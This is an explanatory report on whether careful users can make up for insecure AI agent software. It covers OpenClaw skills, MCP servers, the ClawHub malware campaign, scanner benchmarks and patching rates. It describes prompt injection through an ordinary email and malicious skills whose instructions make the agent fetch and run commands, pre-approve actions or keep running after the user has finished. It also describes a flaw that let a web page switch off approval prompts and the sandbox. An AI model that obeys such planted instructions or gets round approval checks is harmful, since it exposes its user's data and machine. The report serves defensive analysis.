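# Whether careful users can make up for insecure agent software

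## How agents are extended and how they are attacked

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions for a user, such as running commands or sending email. The term is still used loosely. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, gives a similar working description in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) and applies it to chat assistants that can execute code, agents that browse the web and agents that write software.

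Much of what an agent handles comes from strangers. It reads mail from people its user has never met, and it gains new abilities from extensions, third-party add-ons that almost anyone can publish. Users therefore get a lot of advice to be careful. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that for skills, one popular kind of extension, official guidance still amounts to "only install Skills from trusted sources".

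Such advice asks for user caution, meaning protective steps that work only if the user performs them correctly. Vetting means inspecting an extension or its publisher before installing it, updating means installing new versions promptly, and approving means reading and answering the approval prompts that some agents show before they act. The alternative is structural security, meaning controls in the software or its distribution that still work when the user makes a mistake. How well caution can substitute for these controls depends first on how harm can arrive.

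### How a model comes to act

A language model only produces text. The program around it, which developers call the harness, turns some of that text into action. Along with the user's request, the harness gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a list of its inputs. If the model outputs a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context, the text it processes next. The model then chooses another step. One short request from the user may set off many of these rounds, most of which the user never sees.

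Everything in that loop arrives as text in the same context, including the user's request, the tool's description and the body of an email that the tool fetched. Older software solved a version of this problem. Parameterised database queries, for example, send the command separately from data such as a customer's name, so the database doesn't run a command typed into the name field. Li and colleagues draw this comparison for skills, which don't separate instructions from data. The model processes the skill author's instructions in the same way as whatever it fetches while following them.

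What the agent can then do depends on where it runs. An operating system normally gives a program the rights of the person who started it, on the assumption that the program does what that person wants. An agent on a laptop can therefore usually open any file its user can, including keys and passwords saved by other programs, and send their contents over the internet. Developers can limit this access with a sandbox, an enforced restriction on the files, programs and network addresses a process can reach, but not all of them do so by default. According to Li and colleagues, the same skill runs inside a sandbox on Anthropic's hosted service but with the user's full local rights under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code now also has isolation modes that users can turn on.

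### What people install

Extensions used to be more tightly controlled. OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins, available from 2023 to April 2024, ran on the plugin maker's own servers, could perform only the operations declared in a manifest, and had to be reviewed before publication. They were also laborious to write and could not express procedures with many steps, and few people adopted them. Li and colleagues treat them as the baseline that later designs have fallen below.

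An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard introduced in November 2024. The standard reduces the number of connectors needed to link M applications to N tools from up to M × N to M + N, because each application and each tool needs only one. The server lists its tools, and the agent calls them as needed. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model takes in a tool's description as trusted text, so a malicious description can steer the model even if the tool's code is harmless.

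Some MCP servers are remote, and each is expected to serve many agents at once, according to Model Context Protocol documentation. Others are local programs that the user downloads and runs. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025), an attacker who gets a malicious local server installed can execute any command with the rights of the software that launched it. Installation can take a single click. In *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, Delimarsky (2025) objected that a crafted link could make the user's machine run arbitrary commands, and proposed that the software ask for explicit consent first. The protocol's guidance now requires the software to display the full command and get the user's consent. It only recommends running the server in a sandbox, which would still restrict the server if the user approved it by mistake.

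A skill is an extension made of written instructions for the model, often with scripts attached. It is a folder with one required file, which contains a name, a short description and the instructions in ordinary prose. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen products have since adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. An agent loads a skill in stages. At start-up it reads the name and description of every installed skill. When a request seems to match a description, it reads that skill's instructions, then opens any other files and runs any scripts the instructions call for. Only a script's output enters the model's context, not its code.

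Li and colleagues point out that a user who installs a skill expects it to take only the actions declared in its description and optional fields, but installation lets it take any action open to the agent, in every future session. Nothing in the specification confines a skill to what it declares. A skill for tidying PDF files could therefore read the user's mail, if the agent can. A skill can list the tools it needs, but only Claude Code applies the list; Anthropic's toolkit for building other agents does not read it. Users therefore cannot tell from the list alone what the skill will be able to access.

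Browser and editor add-ons are older than agents. A browser add-on is a small program that runs inside the web browser and can let an agent read and click in pages where the user is already logged in. An editor add-on does similar work in the program where developers write code. Editors also accept MCP servers, through a configuration file or an install link of the kind that worried Delimarsky. SafeDep's *The State of MCP Registries* gives an example of such a link for the editor Cursor.

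Users usually find and install all of these through a registry, a public catalogue of extensions such as the Chrome Web Store. Registries differ in what they store. In September 2025, the project behind MCP launched an official MCP Registry in preview and called it a "single source of truth" for MCP servers (Model Context Protocol, 2025). According to Model Context Protocol documentation, it holds only metadata, and each entry points to a package on a general software site such as npm, PyPI or Docker Hub, where the code is stored.

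OpenClaw is one of the agents this advice to users is meant for. Formerly called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, it is a personal assistant that people run on their own machines and talk to through WhatsApp, Slack and other channels. Its skills run with the agent's full privileges, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*. ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry, hosts skills as well as plugins, which are packages of code that extend the program. Anyone with an old enough GitHub account can publish there, according to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*. Automated checks run on published releases, and moderators can hide listings that users report. One command installs a skill and another updates every skill the user has. OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works* says users can see a skill's owner, version history, download and star counts, and security scan result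 before installing it. Product Hunt's *ClawHub*, a promotional listing, claims more than 52,700 tools.

### Four routes to harm

Suppose Ruth keeps the books for a small plumbing firm. She runs OpenClaw on the office laptop with its default settings, and it reads the firm's mail, files the invoices and runs commands. OpenClaw's *Security* describes the defaults as conservative, and they are conservative about taking orders from strangers. On most chat channels, an unknown person who messages the assistant gets a pairing code instead of an answer. But sandboxing is off by default, and commands run on the machine without prompts. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* bases this on the premise that the assistant serves "one trusted operator". Ruth's settings restrict who may talk to the assistant much more than they restrict what it reads or installs.

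Ruth's first piece of bad luck is a malicious extension. She wants to turn photographs of receipts into neat PDF files, so she finds a skill with plenty of stars and installs it. The skill works, but its script also copies the passwords saved on her laptop and sends them away. Because the model receives only the script's output, neither it nor Ruth has any sign of the theft. Li and colleagues recount how researchers at the security firm Cato Networks demonstrated this pattern in December 2025 with a supposed GIF converter that installed ransomware while returning normal results. Other researchers have found malicious skills on ClawHub itself. A skill can also do harm without a script, through a sentence in its instructions or in its description, which the agent loads at every start-up even if Ruth never uses the skill. Deleting the skill may not stop the attack if the skill has already added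 instructions to the files that the agent reads as standing guidance.

Suppose instead that the receipt skill is honest, and that a knowledgeable friend reads every line of it before Ruth installs it. Months later, someone steals the author's password and publishes a harmful update. Ruth has heard that she should keep software current, so she runs the command that updates everything. The skills format does not require her to approve the new version, because the trust she granted attaches to the skill's identity and not to the text her friend read. The thief can therefore reach existing users like Ruth without persuading anyone new to install the skill.

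The skill can become harmful without any change to its own files. Some scripts download the newest version of another person's package each time they run, and some instructions tell the agent to read a web page that its owner can rewrite after the inspection. Li and colleagues cite a survey of 142,836 published skills in which 17,822, or about one in eight, referred to untrusted instructions stored elsewhere. Ruth's friend could have read such a skill with perfect attention and found nothing wrong, because the harmful content had not yet been added.

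An unpatched flaw in the agent's own code is a more familiar problem, and it can cause harm even when no extension is malicious. For example, Ruth opens a project folder that a supplier has shared, and the agent acts on a settings file in it that should not have had that power. Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, found two such flaws in Claude Code. One let a malicious project run commands as the agent started, before the user saw the dialog about whether to trust the project. The other let a project's settings redirect the agent's traffic, including login tokens, to a server the attacker chose. Once the maker has issued a fix, installing it protects users from that particular flaw, but those who delay remain exposed to a flaw that attackers can now read about.

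Prompt injection is text in a page, message or file that the model obeys as if the user had written it. It requires neither a bad extension nor an ordinary software bug. Suppose Ruth's assistant opens an email headed "revised invoice". The email contains instructions, perhaps where she would not see them, for the assistant to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the sender. Frontier Model Forum uses nearly this example and attributes the danger to a combination that practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An assistant that answers a firm's mail has all three almost by definition. The pairing code does not help Ruth, because the attacker emails her, as any customer might, and never messages the assistant.

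Models have become better at ignoring such passages. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* cites a public contest from 2026 with 272,000 attacks, in which 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models now have successors. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also hid it from the user, so the rate of harmful actions alone may have been higher. The same page cites published success rates above 80% against the best defences once human attackers adapt to them. Email costs almost nothing to send, so someone whose inbox is open to anyone may face many attempts, and a 0.5% chance of success on each is less reassuring than it would be for one attack a year.

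In practice, the routes of attack overlap. A malicious skill may do its damage by injecting instructions, and an injected instruction may exploit an unpatched flaw. The routes are still worth separating because each form of caution acts on them at a different point. The table shows what each form of caution could do in principle if the user performs it well.

| Route to harm | Vetting | Updating | Approving |
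|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious extension | Yes, if the harmful part is there to see | No | Sometimes, if a prompt reveals the harmful action |
| Harmful update to a good extension | Only if the user inspects each new version and everything it fetches | No; updating can deliver the harm | Sometimes, if a prompt reveals the harmful action |
| Unpatched flaw in the agent | No | Yes, once a fix exists | Not if the flaw acts before or around the prompt |
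| Prompt injection through ordinary content | No; the user installs nothing | Not reliably; a newer model may resist more attempts | Yes, if a prompt appears and the user recognises the action as foreign |

The bottom row is the problem for anyone who hopes to rely on careful users, because neither vetting nor updating reliably stops an instruction injected into an ordinary email. Vetting her correspondents would probably not protect Ruth either, since a bookkeeper cannot refuse mail from new customers, and an old customer may forward a document without knowing what is in it. Her only remaining precaution is approving commands before they run, but on OpenClaw's default settings the assistant would run the attacker's commands without asking her.

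## Checking an extension before installing it

When Ruth vets her receipt skill before installing it, she judges whether the publisher is likely to write honest software, what the instructions and scripts in the folder do, and how much authority installation grants, which includes everything the skill could get her agent to do with her mail, files and passwords. A good answer on one doesn't carry over to the others. An honest author can publish a skill with far more access than its job needs, and a stranger's skill can be harmless.

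The usual advice combines these judgements. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation, which gives advice about trusted sources and adds that users should "thoroughly audit untrusted skills". OpenClaw tells people browsing ClawHub to start with publishers they trust and to review the permissions a skill requests. Many users also judge skills by popularity. According to Silverfort's *Hijacking trust*, the download count is the first thing they notice in ClawHub's search results. An attack on ClawHub in early 2026 gives a fair idea of how useful each of these checks is.

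### The ClawHub campaign

Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) revealed the attack through an audit of all 2,857 skills then on the registry. Koi counted 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 to one campaign because they used nearly identical tactics. Koi sells protection against malicious extensions, so it has a commercial interest in finding them. But it published the skills' names and the addresses of the attackers' servers, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that a second group, OpenSourceMalware, had flagged the same campaign.

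The malicious skills offered something attractive, such as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker or a tool for summarising YouTube videos, and their pages looked professional. Each page listed a helper program under "Prerequisites" that users had to install first. Windows users had to download an archive and open it with a password given on the page. The password was there because automated scanners can't look inside a locked archive. Mac users had to copy a command from a website and paste it into the Terminal, the window where a Mac accepts typed commands. The command displayed a reassuring web address, then decoded a scrambled line that fetched a program from the attackers' server. Koi identified the Mac program as Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month and which collects saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

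Checking the author would have told a user very little, because a publisher needed only a GitHub account that was at least one week old. Knowing the publisher personally would help more, but Ruth doesn't know anyone who writes skills. Attackers also used familiar names to deceive users. Koi found 29 skills named after ClawHub itself, some with small misspellings to catch people who mistyped the name of the official program.

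Judging skills by popularity was worse than useless, because it led some users to the malware. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills target OpenClaw users* reports that one malicious publisher had almost 7,000 downloads and that its skills were among the most downloaded on the registry. Some of those downloads may not have been real. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly had already published a harmless test skill called "What Would Elon Do" and pushed its count above 4,000. In The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot Moltbot*, he explains that he requested the download address repeatedly, and that ClawHub neither limited the requests nor checked whether they came from the same person. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* describes the download count as ClawHub's way of telling users which skills were safe.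 OpenClaw later appointed O'Reilly as its lead security adviser, but Silverfort afterwards found another flaw that let an attacker push a skill to the top of the rankings. Even an accurate count shows only that many people installed a skill, and most of them may have been relying on the count too.

ClawHub first responded by letting signed-in users report skills and hiding any skill that more than three of them had reported. This helps when the harm is visible, but users who don't notice that a skill has stolen their passwords won't know to report it.

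Reading the files was the check most likely to catch the problem, because the instruction to install a helper was in plain language and a wary reader would have stopped at it. But legitimate skills include similar instructions. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, points out that many skills come with setup steps that users are "trained to trust", including commands to paste and programs to download.

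A few of the other malicious skills took much more expertise to detect. Two contained working code for searching a prediction market, but among hundreds of ordinary lines, one at around line 180 gave the attacker control of the machine whenever the user ran a search. Somebody who read the description and the installation steps would have found nothing wrong. Another skill, presented as a weather tool, read the file where OpenClaw kept its credentials and posted the contents to a web address. A programmer would spot that quickly, but most people who want a weather tool are not programmers.

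By 16 February the registry had grown to over 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had reached 824. The new categories of malicious skills included PDF tools, which Ruth was looking for, and fake security scanners. Koi had just released a skill that checks other skills against its list of known malware. It may well be useful, but Ruth would have to vet it before installing it, and the methods she has for doing so fail to distinguish it from the fake scanners.

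### The authority a skill receives

Most skills don't request permissions, so users often can't follow OpenClaw's advice to review the permissions a skill requests. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) profiled 6,309 listings from ClawHub and skillsmp, a site that indexes skills from public code repositories. They used a language model to infer what each skill could do from every file in its listing, and separately ran the skills in an instrumented sandbox. Half of the listings showed evidence that the skill could run shell commands, the typed commands that control a computer. The share was 35% for reading files, 31% for writing them, 31% for sending data over the network and 13% for reaching credentials.

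Users can see almost none of this at installation. An author may list tools in the header of a skill's instruction file, but only 770 of the 6,061 listings with a readable header declared anything. Of those 770, 59% understated what their files could do, and the share on ClawHub was 88%. The format also has no term for access to passwords, so authors can't declare it there.

Pandey and colleagues explain that a skill's tool list pre-approves tools, though it is easy to misread as a set of limits. In at least one major agent, the listed tools run without a confirmation prompt and every other tool remains available, so a longer list means fewer prompts for the user. The researchers contrast this with Android apps and browser extensions, whose developers tend to request more access than they need because the system blocks whatever they haven't requested. A skill can use tools it doesn't list,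 so its developer has little reason to list them all.

A skill's capabilities don't necessarily make it dangerous, since one that files invoices has to read and write files. The figures also depend on a model's analysis of the code, and the researchers excluded both the most popular skills and the unused ones, so the shares don't describe either site as a whole. But Ruth doesn't need precise figures, because any skill she installs can use whatever her agent can already reach, which on her settings is everything on the office laptop. She can reduce that access only by restricting the agent with built-in controls.

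### Why the counts disagree

Weak checks might not matter much if malicious skills were very rare, but published estimates of how common they are vary so widely that they at first seem incompatible.

Liu, Wang and colleagues used software to search skills' instructions and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, such as disguised code or the collection of passwords. In December 2025 they collected 42,447 skills from skillsmp and a similar site, skills.rest, and analysed the 31,132 left after removing duplicates, very short entries and skills whose source had disappeared. The software found at least one pattern in 26.1% of these skills, and 5.2% contained a pattern that the researchers rated as high severity. They took most of the high-severity patterns as a strong sign of malicious intent, but acknowledge that the method can't reliably distinguish malice from carelessness, or from a risky pattern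 that never harms anyone. Skills for security testing had the highest rate of matches, 67.4%, no doubt partly because tools that simulate attacks closely resemble tools that carry them out.

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, an overlapping team (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 98,380 skills from the same two sites in January 2026 and used pattern searches and a language model to pick out 4,287 candidates for testing. They ran each candidate in an isolated container baited with fake passwords and keys, and recorded its files and network traffic. Two researchers then examined by hand the 762 that did something suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious. A single actor, who mass-produced imitations of known brands, accounted for 54.1% of the malicious skills.

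| Source | Where and when | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | ClawHub, early February 2026 | Skills judged malicious in an audit | 341 of 2,857 (11.9%) |
| Koi, updated | ClawHub, mid-February 2026 | Same | 824 of over 10,700 (about 7.7%) |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp, December 2025 | Skills with a high-severity pattern | 5.2% of 31,132 |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp, January 2026 | Skills confirmed malicious after a test run and manual review | 157 of 98,380 (0.16%) |
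| Pandey and colleagues | ClawHub and skillsmp, July and August 2026 | Skills with a threat verdict from an automated scan | About 5% of 6,309 |

The highest share in the table is about 75 times the lowest. Much of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. The two studies by overlapping teams used the same sites a month apart, and the share fell from 5.2% to 0.16% when the standard changed from suspicious text to confirmed behaviour. The lower figure is reliable only as a minimum, because the team never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern and stopped each run after 60 seconds. A skill that waited two minutes before stealing anything could have gone undetected.

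The choice of registry matters too. ClawHub accepted uploads from almost anyone and was under attack when Koi did its count, while the other two sites mainly index code published elsewhere. However, Liu, Wang and colleagues may have undercounted malicious skills, because 17.3% of the skills they first collected had already disappeared from their source, and they suspect that a disproportionate share of these were malicious.

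Koi's 11.9% counts listings, so it also partly reflects how often one group published. OpenSourceMalware found that one publisher had uploaded 28 versions of the same fake updater. These count as 28 malicious skills, though they are one person's work and a user who recognises one would recognise them all.

These figures don't measure the chance that the next skill Ruth installs will be malicious, because that depends on which skills people install. A malicious skill that ranks first in the search results matters more than fifty that nobody opens. Attackers can fake download counts, which would otherwise be the natural way to weight the estimates.

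### How well people inspect

Hardly anyone has measured whether ordinary users can tell a malicious skill from a safe one. The closest work is a small classroom study, *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (Wen, Chinn and Bai, 2026), in which students in two university cybersecurity courses received three example skills. Each skill combined a harmless script with risky instructions and settings, which told the agent to write new instructions into its own skill file, to treat follow-up actions as already approved, or to keep running after the user had finished work.

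Knowing how to review code seems to have misled the students. When they found nothing wrong in the script, they tended to conclude that the skill was safe. Before the exercise, the researchers asked them what they would check before approving a new tool, extension or skill. Seven of the 11 who responded would have relied on other people's judgement, for instance by checking the source or looking for reviews. Only one mentioned reading the instructions.

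The evidence is thin. Only half of the 22 students answered the surveys, and the researchers didn't collect the worksheets, so they can't say how many students judged each skill correctly. The students' average confidence in deciding what should happen before installation rose from 3.3 to 4.4 on a five-point scale, which may or may not reflect better judgement. Wen and colleagues note that before the exercise, when the students were not well prepared to make this decision, they were more confident about it than about anything else. These were security students, and a bookkeeper would probably do no better.

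Experts with enough time can presumably tell malicious extensions from harmless ones, though the evidence is indirect. Pandey and colleagues had reviewers read every file in 140 listings that their scan had classed as benign. The reviewers found no missed threat, but there may have been none to find, so the result is better evidence of the scan's accuracy than of the reviewers' ability. The lead reviewer also had to reject two plausible accusations. In one, a supposed device fingerprint turned out to be a random identifier that the skill had generated locally.

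Careful reading is also slow. Liu, Wang and colleagues spent two person-months labelling 500 skills by hand, or about a dozen per working day. At that rate, one person would need more than three years to check the 10,700 skills that ClawHub hosted in mid-February.

### Scanning by the registry

Software can read extensions for users. In February 2026, ClawHub began scanning every published skill with VirusTotal. ClawHub bundles the skill's files and computes a fingerprint of the bundle. If VirusTotal has already analysed a bundle with that fingerprint, it returns the existing verdict. Otherwise ClawHub uploads the bundle, and a language model analyses everything in it, starting with the instructions. ClawHub approves skills with a benign verdict, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans all active skills daily.

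This is still vetting, but the platform does it instead of the user. Like a user's own check, it can reach the wrong verdict on a set of files, but it doesn't depend on Ruth's knowledge or attention. If ClawHub blocks a skill, she can't install it from there by mistake, so the block is a form of structural security. A warning is different because it leaves the decision to her.

When OpenClaw announced the scanning, it warned that this was "not a silver bullet". A skill that uses ordinary language to get an agent to do something harmful contains no known virus for a scanner to match. OpenClaw also reminded users that a clean scan doesn't make a skill safe.

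Between February and May 2026, Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two used the prerequisite trick from the original campaign almost unchanged, so any scanner introduced because of that campaign should have caught them. ClawHub's automated audit had passed one and returned no verdict on the other. Another skill contained the old malware followed by 22 megabytes of padding, because many scanners skip very large files. JFrog, another security company, had publicly exposed this skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them, and ClawHub has since added a scanner from NVIDIA. The five cases show that simple attacks were still getting through, but we can't calculate an error rate from them because Unit 42 doesn't report how many skills ClawHub blocked over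 the same months.

Benchmarks come closer to giving an error rate. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined 13 public sources into a dataset of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills. They trained three detectors on part of the dataset and scored them on the rest with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the malicious and benign classes. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the detector's labels for a class that are correct and R is the share of that class that it finds. A perfect detector has a macro-F1 of 1.

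The detectors scored between 0.88 and 0.93 when training and test skills were mixed at random, but between 0.65 and 0.67 when the test skills came from sources absent from the training data. The strongest detector caught 95.6% of the malicious skills from unfamiliar sources, but it also flagged 62.4% of the benign ones. Ready-made scanners missed most of the malware at the settings that produced few false alarms.

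False alarms would be an even bigger problem on a real registry, where most skills are benign. Suppose 50 in every 1,000 skills are malicious. The strongest detector would flag about 48 of them, along with about 593 of the 950 benign ones, so more than nine in ten warnings would be wrong. Users who see that many false warnings will soon stop reading them.

Scanners work better when they have evidence of what a skill does when it runs. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui et al., 2026) tested several scanners on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. The standard version of Cisco's scanner caught 91% of the malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the benign ones. The paper's own system, which adds evidence from a sandboxed run and uses a language model to weigh all the evidence, caught 85% and flagged only five benign skills. If 50 in every 1,000 skills were malicious, as assumed above,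 about one in three of its warnings would be correct. That is a large improvement, although the benign sample was small and the system still missed 12 malicious skills.

### Behaviour that changes after inspection

Even a perfect inspection covers only what is there to inspect, and some extensions change afterwards without any update.

Natalie Zargarov, a researcher at the browser-security firm LayerX, found a campaign known as AiFrame that used 30 Chrome extensions with over 260,000 users in total. The extensions posed as AI assistants, often under names such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. They looked independent but shared the same code and operator. The Chrome Web Store had given several of them its "Featured" label, so checking for the store's endorsement would not have ruled those out.

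The extension that Zargarov examined most closely did little by itself. It covered the browser window with a page from the operator's server that looked like the extension's own interface. The page could make the extension extract the text of whatever the user was viewing, including pages behind a login, and send it back. Half of the 30 extensions also read Gmail messages and could send their text to the operator's servers when the user asked for a summary or a suggested reply.

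A reviewer would expect much of this from an AI assistant, which has to read a page to summarise it. These extensions were dangerous because the operator could change their behaviour from the server at any time, without changing the code in the store or releasing a new version that anyone could check. Zargarov documents what the servers could receive but doesn't establish what the operator did with it, and users had no way to find out either.

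The campaign continued despite takedowns. Less than two weeks after the store removed one extension, an identical copy appeared under a new name. SC Media's *‘AiFrame’ browser attacks continue with fake authenticator, converter extensions* puts the original number of extensions at 32 and reports that researchers later found more tied to the same infrastructure.

Skills can work in the same way. One of the five that Unit 42 found presented itself as a financial adviser. Its instructions were to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server before answering any question, and always to use the referral links in that list. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time without changing the skill's files, so a daily rescan doesn't help much.

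Someone who vets extensions can refuse any that take their instructions or behaviour from a server the publisher controls. They can often see this dependence in the files, even without knowing what the server will send. But this rule would exclude a lot of legitimate software, because many skills refer to instructions stored elsewhere and remote MCP servers run on other people's machines by design.

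### What vetting is good for

Vetting is still worthwhile despite these failures, because a good deal of malware is crude enough for simple checks to catch. In Koi's original list, 338 of the 341 malicious skills depended on users running a separate program or command that the skill's page told them to run. Of those 338, three used a fake login tool and the rest were part of the main campaign. A user who refused all such requests would have avoided nearly the whole list, giving up only the honest skills that also need a helper program.

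The rule has to apply to the agent as well as the user. Unit 42 describes prerequisite sections with instructions written directly for the agent to fetch and run the command. With Ruth's settings, the agent could do this without asking her, so she would have to read the page before the agent did.

Vetting also works better when people share the results. One capable reader who finds a malicious skill can protect everyone who hasn't yet installed it, provided the registry acts. The registries removed all 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues reported. Automated scanning also catches known malware with little effort and makes attackers work harder, though only slightly if 22 megabytes of padding is enough to evade it.

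Organisations are in the best position to check extensions properly. A company can keep an allowlist, a list of approved extensions, and configure its machines to refuse the rest. Unit 42 advises organisations to verify who published a skill and to audit its source files line by line. This is impractical for an individual choosing among thousands of skills, but reasonable for a firm that needs twenty. A specialist who reads a dozen skills a day could audit those in two days for the whole staff. Once the machines enforce the list, the other employees no longer need to judge skills themselves.

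The argument for allowlists rests more on this arithmetic than on any measurement of how they perform with skills. A small plumbing firm also has no specialist to read the skills. The list has to name the exact version the specialist read, because if a skill is approved by name alone, its next update gets in without anyone reading it.

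## Keeping agent software up to date

Users are told to install updates as soon as they come out, but a list of exact approved versions delays every update until somebody has read it. The two conflict partly because "update" can mean a new release of the agent or of an extension. Agent updates come from the agent's maker and often fix flaws in it, while an extension update comes from whoever controls the extension at the time and may fix something or do harm.

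An update can only repair flaws that somebody has found and the maker has agreed to fix. A user who installed the current version of OpenClaw in early February 2026 had every fix then available. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 397 more security advisories, the notices that disclose flaws, between 17 February and 15 April. Later releases may have introduced some of those flaws, but others were presumably already in the version that user had.

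Some risks never get a patch because the maker doesn't regard them as flaws. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), a community review of outside criticism of OpenClaw, classes the missing login for connections from the same machine as a design choice, since OpenClaw trusts that machine. The wide access that Ruth's agent has by default goes unpatched for the same reason. Updating the agent also doesn't help if Ruth's receipt skill is malicious.

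### A flaw that one web page could exploit

Updating works best against flaws like CVE-2026-25253, named after its entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. OpenClaw's control page opens in the browser and connects to the gateway, the program that passes the user's instructions to the agent. The page identifies itself with a token, a secret stored in the browser. Before version 2026.1.29, a link to the control page could include the address of a different gateway, and the page would immediately connect to that gateway and send it the token. According to GitHub's *GHSA-G8P2-7WF7-98MQ* (2026), the official advisory, this affected any installation whose user had logged in to the control page.

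Most people run OpenClaw on their own machine, where nobody on the internet can reach the gateway directly. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) shows how an attacker could still use a stolen token by connecting through the user's browser. Browsers restrict ordinary requests from one website to another, but for WebSockets, a type of connection that stays open in both directions, they leave the receiving program to check which site is connecting. OpenClaw's gateway didn't check, so a malicious page in Ruth's browser could take her token and use it to connect to the gateway on her laptop. The page could then switch off approval prompts, move commands out of the sandbox and run any command. The attack took milliseconds, and Ruth would only have had to visit the page.

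The maintainers fixed the flaw quickly. *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* (Branquinho, 2026) describes how an automated hacking tool built by Branquinho's company, Ethiack, found it on 26 January. Ethiack reported it that evening, and the fix was in the main copy of the code two days later. HEAL Security dates the fixed release to 29 January and The Hacker News (2026) to 30 January.

Attackers could have moved quickly too. Branquinho's post, dated 29 January, links to complete, working attack code. On 1 February, depthfirst, which had found the same flaw independently, published its account, and the official GitHub advisory followed late on 2 February. Anyone who relied on that advisory learned of the flaw about four days after the attack code became public.

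The first fix also relied partly on the user. According to SonicWall's *From Token Theft to Full System Takeover*, version 2026.1.29 made the control page ask for confirmation before it used a new gateway address. A user who clicked yes without thinking could still give the token away. Later versions made the gateway refuse connections from unfamiliar websites, which closes the route through the browser whatever the user clicks. Ruth needed both updates. Neither would have cancelled a stolen token, so depthfirst advised users who suspected a leak to replace their tokens.

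### The case for updating promptly

Security specialists have long recommended prompt updating. In a survey published in 2015, Iulia Ion, Robert Reeder and Sunny Consolvo of Google asked 231 security experts and 294 other internet users for the three most important things they did to stay safe online. Installing updates was the experts' most common answer, given by 35% of them but only 2% of the other users.

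The gateway's new check shows why experts value updates so highly. It stops the published attack and other attacks that depend on an unfamiliar website connecting to a local gateway, including ones nobody has written yet. Ruth doesn't have to understand WebSockets to benefit. She types one command to install the new version and another to restart the gateway. Vetting a skill properly would take her far longer and protect her only from that skill.

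Updating also becomes more valuable once a flaw is public. Before 29 January, an attacker had to find the flaw or hear of it privately. After that date, someone with little skill could copy the code, and it would work only on people who hadn't updated.

Some non-experts in the 2015 survey held off on updates because they doubted that updates were safe, and one worried that automatic updates could deliver malicious content. The experts' case for updating is much stronger for a browser or an operating system from a large company. The doubt is more reasonable when the update is to an agent skill written by a stranger.

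### How many installations stay unpatched

Many people don't update their agent software. On 9 February, about ten days after the fixed version came out, the security-ratings company SecurityScorecard published a scan that found 40,214 OpenClaw control panels anyone on the internet could reach. According to the breakdown reproduced in the community review, 39.5% were still branded Clawdbot, the original name, 38.5% were branded Moltbot and only 22% were branded OpenClaw. The review takes the two older names, 78% of the total, to mean versions without the January fixes, and adds that some of the remaining 22% may also have been out of date.

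The branding is only a rough guide to the version, and the scan's other figures are hard to reconcile with it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the scan flagged 12,812 installations as vulnerable to remote code execution, meaning an attacker could run programs on them. That is about 32% of 40,214. But the same article says that 63% of observed deployments were exploitable, and SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* puts the vulnerable share at 35.4%. Probably at least a large minority of these installations, and perhaps most, were open to attack.

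None of this covers installations like Ruth's, which an outside scan can't detect. People who leave a control panel open to the internet may also be worse than average at updating. A single scan can't show whether anyone is patching, because new users keep arriving. SecurityScorecard's Jeremy Turner said that the number of exposed systems usually falls after the first scan for a vulnerability, but the number of exposed OpenClaw systems was rising as more people adopted it.

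*Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used daily scans from February 2025 to February 2026 to track publicly reachable copies of Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware. As with agent software, people set up Ollama themselves and have to keep it current, although it isn't an agent. For each of five security fixes, the researchers identified the internet addresses running an older version, starting on the day of the fix's release or, for fixes from 2024, near the start of the study. By the end of the study, between 0.43% and 2.90% of those addresses had moved to a fixed version.

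The overall share of old versions can make updating look more common than it is. In the two months after Ollama fixed a flaw that let attackers bypass authentication, the share of installations below the fixed version fell from 61% to 41%. Xu and colleagues found that this happened mainly because old installations disappeared and new ones started with newer software. Some new installations also lacked fixes. For each fix, between 882 and 1,796 addresses first appeared after the starting date with a version that didn't include it. The most common version across the whole year was from 2024 and had a known flaw that let attackers run code.

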